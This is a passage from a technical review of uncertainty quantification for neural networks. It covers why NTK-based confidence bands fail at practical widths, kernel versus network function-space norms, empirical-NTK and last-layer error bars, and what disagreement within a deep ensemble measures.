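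In a separate experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured how far the final weights had moved from the starting ones. In a two-layer network, the relative change approached zero as the width grew, as the theory predicts. In WideResNets trained to high accuracy, the change remained large even at widths beyond those used in practice. When they trained the WideResNets only briefly, the networks looked more like kernel methods but learned the tasks less well.

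The bandit test applied NeuralUCB's own multiplier to six standard classification datasets. Each class was an action, and choosing the correct class earned a reward. For a three-layer network, the multiplier soon became so large that predicted rewards had almost no effect on the algorithm's choices, and it took the actions with the largest s(x). It did worse than every alternative except random choice, which it often failed to beat. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference.

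The formula explains why. With λ = 1, the first correction after t rounds is

c₁ = √( 1 + C·m^(−1/6)·√(ln m)·L⁴·t^(7/6) ),

where the proof leaves the constant C unspecified. If C = 1, a two-layer network after 1,000 rounds has c₁ ≈ 220 at width 100 and c₁ ≈ 120 at width 10 million. The other two corrections enlarge β further. Almost all of the band's width at these sizes comes from the allowance for not being a kernel method, and very little from uncertainty about the rewards.

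A constant multiplier of 0.01 gave the lowest regret. Wenger and colleagues found it by trying several values, which an engineer with a single live system can't do. Fitting the scale of s(x) by marginal likelihood while the algorithm ran gave nearly the same regret. This is a practical way to tune an exploration score, but it has the problem with fitted scales described earlier, and low regret doesn't imply coverage. With a multiplier of 0.01, the algorithm chooses almost entirely by predicted reward, so these datasets probably need little exploration. They are a weak test of whether s(x) is large in the right places.

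Wenger and colleagues limit their claim to architectures in current use, and much wider networks or other parametrisations might still fit a theory. They accept that NTK-based methods may work at practical sizes, but argue that the kernel regime is a poor explanation when they do. They tested fully connected networks and WideResNets, so they have no direct measurements for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

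### Wide networks whose features change

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that whether a network approaches the kernel regime as it gets wider depends on how the starting weights, the multipliers inside the network and the learning rate change with width. When it does, the guarantee should improve with scale.

Suppose the one-hidden-layer network has a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, and a learning rate m times larger. Each weight's effect on the output is then of order 1/m, so changing the output by a fixed amount requires the weights to move by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's width. The values φ(wⱼx) inside the network therefore change during training, which is called feature learning, and the kernel changes with them.

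Yang and Hu consider a family of such scaling rules for deep networks. Some make training blow up as the width grows, and others leave the function unchanged. Yang and Hu prove that every remaining rule leads either to a limit with feature learning or to a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but not both. The NTK parametrisation leads to a kernel method, as does the standard parametrisation once the learning rate shrinks like 1/m to keep training stable. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation changes every layer as much as possible without making training blow up. The results concern infinite width and a training time that doesn't grow with width, so they are consistent with feature learning in ordinary finite networks under the standard parametrisation.

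In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves the last layer's features essentially the same as at the random start, so they cannot help with a new task. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random with the NTK, but the two groups separated in the feature-learning limit. On word analogies and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples, the feature-learning limit beat both the NTK and finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

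Their method for computing limits also applies to transformers. If a transformer's learning rates and starting weights follow a feature-learning rule, making it wider therefore need not bring it any closer to a fixed kernel. The kernel at the end of training then depends on the labels, including their noise, which violates the theorem's first premise at every width.

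## Functions that networks learn and fixed kernels do not

When a network's kernel changes during training, an engineer could instead run kernel regression on the same data with a kernel fixed in advance. The theorem's band would then apply if the target had a moderate norm in that kernel's space. But even a single neuron, which is about the simplest target a network can learn, has a very large norm there.

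### One neuron in d dimensions

Let the input x be a list of d numbers, drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d. The target is

f(x) = φ(w·x),

where φ is a known function and w is an unknown direction of length 1. Since f varies along only one direction, learning it amounts to finding w. Song Mei and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent on a one-neuron network does this for suitable φ. With n samples, the average squared error is of order (d ln d)/n, so the network needs roughly d ln d samples. For d = 1,000 that is about 6,900.

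Kernel regression needs far more samples. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) study all kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. These include the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual random starting weights. They split the target into parts by polynomial degree and prove that, for large d, a kernel method with far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) samples learns nothing about the parts of degree above ℓ. Such kernel methods need close to d³ samples (a billion for d = 1,000) to beat a constant guess on x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on only one coordinate.

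Unless φ is a polynomial, a neuron has parts of arbitrarily high degree, so the kernel's error stays above some positive level for every sample size that is a fixed power of d. That level can be low. For the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0), the most common choice in practice, the kernel leaves at least 27% of the neuron's variance unexplained with far fewer than d² samples, at least 3.3% with far fewer than d⁴, and at least 1.4% with far fewer than d⁶. Someone who only wants decent average predictions might accept these errors, but the band depends on the norm.

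### The norm of a neuron

The squared norm of f adds up the squared coefficients of f, each divided by an eigenvalue of the kernel. A kernel that depends only on angles cannot favour any direction, so all polynomial patterns of the same degree share one eigenvalue. There are about d^k/k! independent patterns of degree k. If k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues of all patterns add up to 1, so each eigenvalue of degree k is at most about k!/d^k. Hence

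‖f‖² ≥ (mean square of the degree-k part of f) · d^k/k!, approximately, for every k.

For a ReLU neuron in 1,000 dimensions, the degree-2 part alone requires a norm of at least 200, the degree-4 part about 17,000, and the degree-6 part about 1.7 million. The requirement keeps growing with the degree, so the neuron has no finite norm under any of these kernels, and no value of B satisfies the theorem.

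An engineer might settle for a band around a smoother function close to the neuron. If that function keeps the neuron's parts up to degree 4, B still has to be at least 17,000. The multiplier β is at least B, so at an input measured once, where s(x) is about 0.1, the band is at least ±1,700, while the neuron's values rarely exceed 4. Narrowing the band to ±1 at that input would take about three million repeated measurements with λ = 0.01. The parts left out would also act like noise with a nonzero mean, which the theorem does not allow.

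Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a related result with an exponential rate. They consider sums Σ uᵢfᵢ(x) of r random features, where training adjusts only the weights uᵢ. The features can be almost anything, including deep networks with random weights. For some ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length d², an average squared error of at most 1/50 requires

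r · max |uᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d)

for some constant c > 0. A function with RKHS norm B needs only polynomially many features in B, with moderate weights, to reach a fixed accuracy. So B must grow exponentially with d for kernels built from such features. The neuron is very steep and its outputs can be of order d², which makes an error of 1/50 a strict demand. The result of Ghorbani and colleagues holds for a neuron of ordinary steepness, but with a weaker rate, and neither result implies the other.

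### Concentrated and spread-out weight

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, explains the gap by comparing two ways to measure the same infinitely wide network. Write the network as an average over all possible neurons φᵥ,

f(x) = ∫ p(v) φᵥ(x) dτ(v),

where τ is a fixed probability distribution over neurons, such as the uniform one, and p(v) is the weight on neuron v. Several choices of p may give the same f. The first norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ |p| dτ, the total weight. The second is the smallest possible value of √(∫ p² dτ). Bach calls the two function spaces F₁ and F₂. F₂ is an RKHS, with kernel ∫ φᵥ(x)φᵥ(x') dτ(v), and F₁ is larger.

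Suppose we spread a total weight of 1 evenly over a fraction ε of the neurons, so that p = 1/ε there and 0 elsewhere. The total weight is 1 for any ε, but the second measure is 1/√ε. In 100 dimensions, only about 7 × 10⁻³² of all directions lie within 30 degrees of w, so confining the weight to them makes the second measure, used for F₂, about 4 × 10¹⁵. Other choices of p may give a smaller value, but in general no p with a finite value produces exactly one neuron. In F₁, all the weight can be on one neuron, so a single neuron has norm at most 1.

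This makes F₁ much better suited to targets that depend on a few unknown directions. Apart from logarithmic factors, Bach's bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/(s+3)) if f depends on s directions, and like n^(−1/(d+3)) without that assumption. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples with s = 1, compared with 2¹⁰³ times as many with d = 100 and no such assumption.

The bounds require finding the best function in F₁, and nobody has an efficient method for that. The natural algorithm adds one neuron at a time, and finding the best neuron to add is NP-hard for ReLUs, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (2021) proves that learning with the F₁ norm is itself NP-hard. It also studies norms based on ∫ |p|^q dτ for other powers q. For any q above 1, a number of random neurons polynomial in the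 sample size is enough, although the matrix formulas of kernel regression no longer apply.

### A norm that no kernel has

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) shows that no RKHS, whether F₂ or one with a different kernel, can reproduce the F₁ norm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The paper defines a function's complexity as half the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks, of any width, that represent it or come arbitrarily close. The sum excludes offsets and one linear term. Weight decay, a standard penalty in training, pushes this sum down.

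A neuron with output weight a and an inner weight vector of length c contributes (a² + c²)/2 to the penalty. Scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged and can lower this contribution to |a|·c. The penalty therefore becomes the sum of |a|·c over all neurons, which is a total weight, as in F₁.

Every norm that comes from an inner product, and so every RKHS norm, obeys the parallelogram law:

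‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Let f and g be two ReLU neurons with output weight 1 and inner weight vectors of length 1 that point in different directions. Each has cost 1. Neither their sum nor their difference can be written more cheaply than with both neurons, so each of those costs 2. The left-hand side is then 4 + 4 = 8 and the right-hand side is 2 + 2 = 4. (The directions must not be exactly opposite. In that case the difference is a linear function, which is free, and the law holds.)

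So no choice of kernel makes kernel regression equivalent to training such a network with weight decay, though kernel regression may still predict at least as well on a particular dataset.

### Data on which kernels keep up

On some image datasets, kernels do about as well as networks. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer network, its linearised versions and the corresponding kernels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. All of them reached comparable accuracy.

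Their explanation is that the images have a helpful structure. Most of the variation between images is in their coarse, low-frequency content, and the labels depend mainly on that content too. In their simplified model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs vary r² times as much along those directions as along the others. The kernel then behaves as if the dimension were

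d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ samples. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a degree-4 target takes about 10¹² samples if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If r² = 64, it takes about 65,000.

To test this, they added noise to the fine detail of the pictures in both the training and test data. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, and the network's fell much less. They also replaced the coarse content with noise, which forces a classifier to rely on the fine detail. The kernels again lost more accuracy, both on Fashion-MNIST and in a comparison between a small convolutional network and its NTK on CIFAR-10. The model is very stylised, but it predicted the direction of all these effects.

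The same structure can reduce the required norm. If all inputs lie in a known 16-dimensional subspace, f only needs a small norm as a function on that subspace. The degree-4 part of a ReLU neuron then requires a norm of about 5 instead of 17,000. But the band would cover only inputs in the subspace, and we would have to know that the labels depend on those directions. Training a network can find useful directions, but a kernel built from the trained features depends on the labels.

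Other functions suit a kernel better than a network. *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks* (Kumar, Parhi and Belkin, 2025) constructs one by adding up infinitely many bumps of the squared-exponential kernel, with heights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the bumps are far apart, the squared RKHS norm is close to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. The network norm behaves more like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. With suitably placed centres, the function has a finite RKHS norm and an infinite network norm.

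The construction needs an unbounded set of inputs, because the bumps have to keep moving apart. On a bounded set, every function in this RKHS also has a finite network norm. Pixel values are bounded, so the result has little bearing on images, but it shows that neither space contains the other in general.

### Confidence bands without a Hilbert space

A single neuron has a network norm of at most 1 in any number of dimensions, so bounding the network norm instead of the RKHS norm would make B moderate again. However, the proof of the band does not carry over directly, because two of its steps use an inner product and the network norm does not come from one.

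F₁ is a reproducing kernel Banach space, a function space with a norm but not necessarily an inner product, in which the norm still limits the value of f at each input. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, develop this description of one-hidden-layer networks. A version of the bias step survives. For any weights hᵢ on the observations,

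|f(x) − Σ hᵢf(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ · max |φᵥ(x) − Σ hᵢφᵥ(xᵢ)|,

where ‖f‖ is the F₁ norm and the maximum is over all neurons v. In an RKHS, a matrix formula gives the corresponding factor. Here, computing it means searching for the worst neuron, which is the same NP-hard problem as finding the best neuron to add. The weights hᵢ also have to work for every possible neuron at once, so the bound gains nothing from the fact that f contains only a few.

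Less of the noise step carries over, because it averages the gambler's wealth over draws from a Gaussian process, whose covariance must be symmetric and positive definite. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore state their version of the inequality for Hilbert spaces. In the Banach spaces of neural networks, as Bartolucci and colleagues point out, the reproducing kernel is typically neither symmetric nor positive definite, so it cannot serve as a covariance. Averaging over another distribution of functions would still give a valid inequality, but there would generally be no usable formula for computing it.

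Coverage alone is easy to get, because Flynn and Reeb's approach carries over. When the noise is independent and normal with a known standard deviation, the method keeps only the functions with network norm at most B whose sum of squared residuals is no larger than the 99th percentile of the sum of squared noise. The highest and lowest values of these functions at each x form a confidence band with at least 99% coverage. These values are computable in an RKHS, but in F₁ finding them requires a search over infinitely many neurons. If an algorithm misses the true maximum, its band is too narrow and 99% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

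There seems to be no published counterpart of the explicit multiplier β for these spaces. *Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces with the l1 Norm II* (2011) proves a high-probability guarantee for a related space, whose norm sums the absolute weights on kernel functions. The guarantee bounds the average error, up to an unspecified constant, but not the error at every input. Newer bands, such as the one from Teutsch and colleagues, still assume an RKHS and a known B.

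Someone would also have to supply B for the network norm, because data give no upper limit on it, just as they give none on the RKHS norm. Ongie and colleagues compute that in three dimensions, a smooth bump of height 1 and radius ε has a norm of about 46/ε, which grows without limit as the bump narrows. The norm also depends on the depth of the network. In two dimensions, a pyramid-shaped function that is zero outside a square has an infinite norm for networks with one hidden layer, but a finite network with two hidden layers represents it exactly. An engineer would therefore have to know what depth suits the target to choose a meaningful B.

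## Treating a trained network as a Gaussian process

Practitioners who want error bars for a network usually train it in the standard way and then run Gaussian process regression using the trained network's features, rather than choosing a function space first. Because the kernel comes from a finite network that has already learned its features, they don't have to assume that the network is in the kernel regime.

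### Linearising around the final weights

As before, we linearise the network, but now around θ̂, the weights at the end of training, so g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ̂. The inner products g(x)·g(z) form the empirical NTK. If θ − θ̂ has a standard normal prior, the linearised network is a Gaussian process with this kernel and the trained network as its mean. The formula for s²(x) from Gaussian process regression then gives the variance, and the trained network's output is the prediction.

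An older method arrives at the same variance without mentioning kernels. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution centred on its peak, and takes the covariance from the curvature there. For a network, this curvature includes second derivatives of the output. They are expensive to compute, and they can make the curvature negative in some directions, in which case no normal distribution fits. The standard shortcut drops them. For squared loss this leaves the matrix F/σ² + I, where F = Σ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ, and the linearised network then has the variance

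s²(x) = σ² g(x)ᵀ(F + σ²I)⁻¹g(x).

This agrees with the kernel formula by a matrix identity. The method is called the linearised Laplace approximation. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalence for the case where θ̂ is the peak of the posterior.

Ananth and Yue (2026) interpret the variance geometrically in *AdaptNTK*. As σ² shrinks to zero, s(x) becomes the distance from g(x) to the nearest combination of the training gradients. An input therefore gets a large error bar if some change in the weights would alter its output without changing the outputs at the training inputs.

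Both formulas require impractically large matrices for large problems. The kernel formula's matrix has a row for every label. With a million labels it has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and a classifier needs a row for every class of every example. The Laplace formula's matrix has a row for every weight, so a network with 124 million weights needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers avoid building the full matrices by sampling, compressing the gradients, or using only the last layer.

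### Sampling

NUQLS, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025), avoids both matrices. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to the trained weights, then runs gradient descent on the linearised network until it fits the training data again. It repeats this for several random perturbations and reports the spread of the resulting predictions.

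Gradient descent on the linearised network can move the weights only along combinations of the training gradients, so it removes only the part of the perturbation that disturbs the training outputs. The remaining perturbation shifts the output at a new input by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of γ times the distance that Ananth and Yue describe. Wilson and colleagues prove that the samples follow the Gaussian process for squared loss, provided the training gradients are linearly independent. The proof does not cover cross-entropy loss, so it does not apply to most classifiers. The user can also rescale γ after sampling, so the overall width of the error bars comes from tuning rather than theory.

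On Protein, a standard regression problem from the UCI collection, NUQLS took 1.4 seconds once the network had been trained. A deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts, took 1,015 seconds. The expected calibration error, an average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.002 for NUQLS and 0.011 for the ensemble. The ensemble had the better log score on another dataset, Kin8nm.

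For images, Wilson and colleagues used LeNet5, a small network, on the MNIST handwritten digits. NUQLS lowered the calibration error from 0.008 for the single network to 0.003. It took 106 seconds, while the ensemble took 2,845. They also measured how well each method's uncertainty separates digits from images in a different dataset, using AUROC, the probability that a random image from the other dataset gets a higher uncertainty score than a random digit. AUROC was 0.930 for NUQLS, 0.932 for the ensemble and 0.888 for the single network.

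### Compressed gradients for molecules

Ananth and Yue work with networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix with p rows, which turns millions of entries into p. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the compression changes s²(x) by at most ε(λ + s²(x)) at each of q chosen inputs if p is at least a constant times (d + ln(q/δ))/ε². Here d is the effective dimension,

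d = Σ aⱼ/(aⱼ + λ),

where the aⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix with the new input included. (The theorem uses the largest d over the q inputs.) An eigenvalue far above λ counts as nearly 1 and one far below λ as nearly 0, so the number of weights doesn't matter.

On rMD17, a dataset of small-molecule configurations, the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the actual force error was 0.68. It was 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.35 for dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Yet dropout had the lowest calibration error after all the methods were recalibrated. Recalibration corrects the average size of the error bars, but it can't make them larger where the force errors are larger.

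Because s(x) doesn't depend on the labels, Ananth and Yue can update it as soon as they choose an input to measure, before they know the result. They use this to choose batches of 50 configurations that don't duplicate one another. On Transition-1X, a dataset of reacting molecules, their method needed about 450 labelled configurations to reach a force error that the ensemble reached with close to 1,000. A timed run took 2,423 seconds, against 6,225 for the ensemble. These are good results for an uncertainty score, but they don't measure coverage. Ananth and Yue also caution that force errors can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole simulation.

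### Whether the last layer is enough

In most networks the last layer is linear, so the output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the activations of the final hidden layer. The gradient with respect to w is φ(x). Keeping only these gradients gives the kernel φ(x)·φ(z) and a square matrix with one row per feature. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 2,048 such features, the matrix has about 4 million entries.

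Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, found that this shortcut loses almost no accuracy, though many researchers expected it to because it ignores uncertainty about all the earlier layers. Their theory compares the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels for networks with random weights, as the width and the number of examples grow in proportion. The last layer does worse only when the examples far outnumber the units, and that disadvantage disappeared when Wilson and colleagues trained small networks. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory, which assumes labels that are pure noise and so can't show which kernel is better when there is something to learn.

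On nine UCI regression datasets, neither version was consistently ahead. The same was true for image classifiers up to ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. The only language model in the comparison was the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, from 2019, which they adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how well the uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, again by AUROC:

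| | AUROC | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The film-review classifier is much smaller than current language models. It also chooses between only two answers, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that the last layer alone gives error bars that are too small. Their remedy predicts the gradients of the earlier layers from the last-layer features by least squares. If the fitted matrix is A, the kernel becomes

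φ(x)ᵀ(I + AᵀA)φ(z).

The extra term AᵀA can only widen the prior, and the variance is provably never smaller than with the plain last layer. The matrix to invert stays the same size.

In a bandit problem where the best action rarely pays off, regret with the richer features was 21.8% of that from random choice, compared with 55.8% with the plain last layer. On CIFAR-10 images, the richer features lowered the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.029, but dropout had a lower error of 0.013.

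Part of the disagreement may come from the scale of the error bars. The proof compares the two kernels under the same prior variance, and a user who finds the last-layer error bars too small could raise that variance. Rescaling can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because multiplying every error bar by the same number leaves AUROC unchanged. When Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained on red wines and used uncertainty to detect white ones, AUROC was 0.96 with the richer features and 0.88 without them.

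Wilson and colleagues suggest that a network's uncertainty lies in how it uses its features, not in the features themselves. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because both versions linearise around a single set of weights and so leave out the quite different features that another training run might have learned. The members of a deep ensemble learn different features, and ensembles performed best on the image tasks where training them was feasible.

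### Error bars for weather forecasts

*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez, 2026) applies the last-layer method to four large weather models: FourCastNetV2, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS. These models forecast global weather several days ahead but give no error bars, and training several copies of each would be very expensive. The paper tests the method on 100 start dates in 2021, each three days before a flood, storm or other disaster, and all later than the models' training data.

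The raw error bars were much too small. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes typically covered far fewer, for example 50%. Miñoza and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard deviations by a factor chosen separately for each weather variable and lead time. After this correction, the intervals for air temperature near the ground covered 89% to 91% of outcomes for all four models, at lead times from 6 hours to 5 days.

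That coverage comes from the scale factor. Intervals of constant width would also reach 90% with a suitable factor, so coverage is a poor test of the Gaussian process. A better test is whether s(x) is larger when the forecast is worse. For AIFS, the rank correlation between s(x) and forecast error was between 0.25 and 0.33, and for the other models it was weaker. For Pangu-Weather, the calculation was numerically unstable and produced some enormous standard deviations.

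### A kernel that depends on the noise

The formula for β applies to any kernel, so someone could compute it for the empirical NTK and draw the theorem's band around the network's predictions. But the proof would not hold if the network had trained on the same labels, because the noise step requires the weight on each label's error to be fixed before that error is known. A kernel learned from the labels lets the weight depend on the error.

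An extreme example shows how badly the band can fail. Suppose f is zero everywhere and 1,000 labels contain nothing but noise of standard deviation 0.1. A network memorises them and ends up with a single last-layer feature that equals 10yᵢ at each training input. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the log-determinant is only about 11.5, because there is only one feature. Even with a generous B = 2,

β = 2 + √(11.5 + 9.2) ≈ 6.6.

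Regression on this feature reproduces the noise almost exactly, so the error at each training input is |yᵢ|. But s(xᵢ) is only about |yᵢ|/32, because the regression treats the thousand labels as independent measurements of one coefficient. The error is therefore about 32 standard deviations, and the band misses f at every training input.

Most networks memorise less than this. However, the log-determinant counts only the features that training ended with, not how many others it could have produced to fit the noise, and this problem can't be detected from the formula for β.

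### Features from separate data

A simple fix is to split the labels, train the network on one part and run the regression on the other. The features are then fixed before the regression uses its noisy labels, so the theorem's first premise holds again. The weather models nearly do this, because their features date from before 2021. The regression can also model the network's remaining errors, and B then only has to bound the norm of the difference between f and the network.

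B is still unknown. With the full empirical NTK, the data again put no upper limit on it, because there are usually more weights than labels. If f were exactly a linear combination of 4,096 last-layer features, a million labels would normally determine the coefficients well, and ordinary least squares would give a band without any B. But any part of f that the features can't express again acts like noise with a nonzero mean, and such a part can remain even when the features are good enough for accurate predictions.

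Deep kernel learning avoids a strictly linear last layer by feeding the network's features into an ordinary kernel:

k(x, z) = k₀(ψ(x), ψ(z)),

where ψ is the network and k₀ might be the squared-exponential kernel. van Amersfoort (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation*, uses such kernels to get uncertainty estimates from a single pass through a network, and devotes a chapter to a failure called feature collapse. If ψ gives a strange input the same features as a familiar one, the kernel treats the two as identical, and the strange input gets the familiar one's small error bar. Every function in the RKHS must also take the same value at both inputs. If f doesn't, no B is large enough.

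Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derive error bounds and apply them to kernels of this kind. They assume independent noise with mean zero that never exceeds a known E. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ s(x)·√(B² − c) + E·√(2 ln(2/δ) Σ hᵢ²),

where the hᵢ are again the weights on the observations and c is a number computed from the data, which allows for the part of the norm that the observations already account for. There is no log-determinant because this guarantee is pointwise. Reed and colleagues extend it to a region by taking the largest width found there, but this doesn't make the intervals hold at all inputs at once.

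A second version of the bound replaces the last term with E·Σ|hᵢ|, the largest error the noise could cause. It holds with certainty at every input. It also holds when the kernel is learned from the same labels, provided that B is valid for the learned kernel, because it covers every possible noise sequence.

Their largest test was a simulated car with five state variables and noise of at most 0.2. The table gives averages over 10,000 test points, adding up the errors in all the outputs:

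| Kernel | Actual error | Bound with 95% probability | Bound with certainty | Abbasi-Yadkori's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.51 | 5.60 | 10.33 | 14.0 |
| With network features | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 4.34 |

The network features make every bound much tighter, but only if the same B is valid for both kernels. Reed and colleagues call this assumption "feasible", reasoning that a network tends to make inputs more similar. They give no proof, and the assumption can fail when features collapse.

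The norm bound B is doubtful even for the plain kernel. One of their examples sets B = 10 for the function 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂, but the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains no linear function other than zero, so this function's norm is infinite. Some functions in the space come very close to it on a bounded region, which is presumably why the bounds still held in the experiment. The network in that example had two hidden layers of 16 units each and trained on 1,000 points, so the method is still far from handling networks of ordinary size.

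Reed and colleagues also use their intervals to certify that a simulated pendulum stays within safe limits. This requires intervals that hold at every state at once, so the version with certainty is appropriate. That version guarantees a 92.3% probability that the pendulum stays safe for one time step.

### A million labels

If the features came from separate data, f were exactly linear in them, and B were known, we could calculate whether the band is narrow enough to be useful.

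Take a million labels and 4,096 last-layer features, with k(x, x) = 1, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Assume that the features are evenly spread, meaning that inputs vary equally in every direction of feature space. All the eigenvalues of F are then about 1,000,000/4,096 ≈ 244, and

ln det(I + K/λ) = 4,096 × ln(1 + 244/0.01) ≈ 41,400

β = B + √(41,400 + 9) ≈ B + 203

s ≈ √(0.01/244) ≈ 0.0064.

The guaranteed half-width is β·s, or about 1.3 + 0.0064B. Two standard deviations would be 0.013.

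Suppose that f has a root-mean-square size of 1. Each direction carries only 1/4,096 of the variation in the features, so B must be at least 64. Even with a million labels, the half-width is then 1.7, which is larger than the typical size of f, so the band is vacuous. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1.28 million labels, the same settings give a half-width of 0.6 before adding anything for B.

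At one input chosen in advance, ±0.013 is about right for the effect of the noise. The band is a hundred times wider because it has to hold at every input, and much of that width is unavoidable if any combination of features can occur. The noise in 4,096 coefficients nearly always produces an error of about 64 standard deviations in some direction, and an optimiser or attacker who can steer the features freely could find that direction. For normal noise and inputs fixed in advance, a multiplier of about 66 would be enough to cover the noise, instead of 203, but the half-width would still be 0.42.

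For n labels and m evenly spread features, the noise part of the half-width is roughly

R · m · √(ln(n/(mλ))) / √n.

With 4,096 features, reducing the guaranteed half-width to 0.1, the size of the noise in one measurement, takes about 260 million labels. Reducing two standard deviations to 0.1 takes only 16,000. If a developer increases the features and labels in proportion, the standard deviation stays the same but the guaranteed half-width grows like √n, until the norm limit alone gives a tighter bound.

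The features of real networks are not evenly spread. Usually a few directions carry most of the variation, and the eigenvalues decay. The effect on the band depends on how fast they do so:

| Share of variation in the j-th direction | Log-determinant | β | Typical s | Guaranteed half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41,400 | B + 203 | 0.0064 | 1.3 + 0.0064B |
| Proportional to 1/j² | 13,800 | B + 118 | 0.0061 | 0.72 + 0.0061B |
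| Halves each time | 238 | B + 16 | 0.0005 | 0.008 + 0.0005B |

If the eigenvalues decay like 1/j², the noise part of the band shrinks by barely half, because a million labels measure nearly all of the 4,096 directions and each measured direction adds to the log-determinant. If they decay exponentially, only about 26 directions rise above the noise, and the band becomes narrow enough to use.

Published evidence on the rate of decay is mixed. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues cite a proof that the NTK eigenvalues of certain deep networks decay as a power of j, the less helpful kind of decay. Wilson and colleagues report that last-layer features often barely vary in many directions. Ananth and Yue found that compressing the gradients to 128 numbers worked as well as keeping 2,048, which suggests a small effective dimension, although they tested the choice of training data, not the width of a band.

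Fast decay also makes B more important. If each share is half the previous one and f has typical size 1, then f has a norm of 1.4 when it varies only along the first direction, and the half-width is below 0.01. When f varies only along the 20th direction, its norm is 1,024 and the half-width is 0.53. The band is therefore narrow only if f depends mainly on the directions in which the features vary most.

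## What disagreement within a deep ensemble measures

The more the predictions of a deep ensemble's networks differ on an input, the larger the error bar there. Computing these error bars doesn't require choosing a kernel or supplying a norm bound B.

### The method and the usual reading

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole dataset, usually in its own random order. For regression, member j outputs a mean mⱼ(x) and a noise variance vⱼ(x). An ensemble of M members predicts the average m̄(x) of the means, with variance

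(1/M) Σ vⱼ(x) + (1/M) Σ (mⱼ(x) − m̄(x))².

The first term estimates the noise in the outcomes. The second is the disagreement, which practitioners read as epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried 5 to 15 members. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that five clearly improved on a single network and that more than ten added little. Five members are enough for a good average but give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the outputs at some input are normally distributed over random starts, the standard deviation estimated from five members is less than half the true value about 9% of the time, even with the usual small-sample correction.

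*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which trains ten networks to imitate simulated car crashes, gives the usual interpretation of ensemble disagreement. Networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions, so their disagreement reflects what the training data leave undetermined. The networks agree where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same data, but can differ where data are scarce.

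But members can also agree because the training method favours one particular function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that make predictions about linked items. The members converged to very similar functions from different random starts, which the paper attributes to the way these networks smooth information over neighbouring items. Their agreement is therefore a poor indicator of whether there were enough data.

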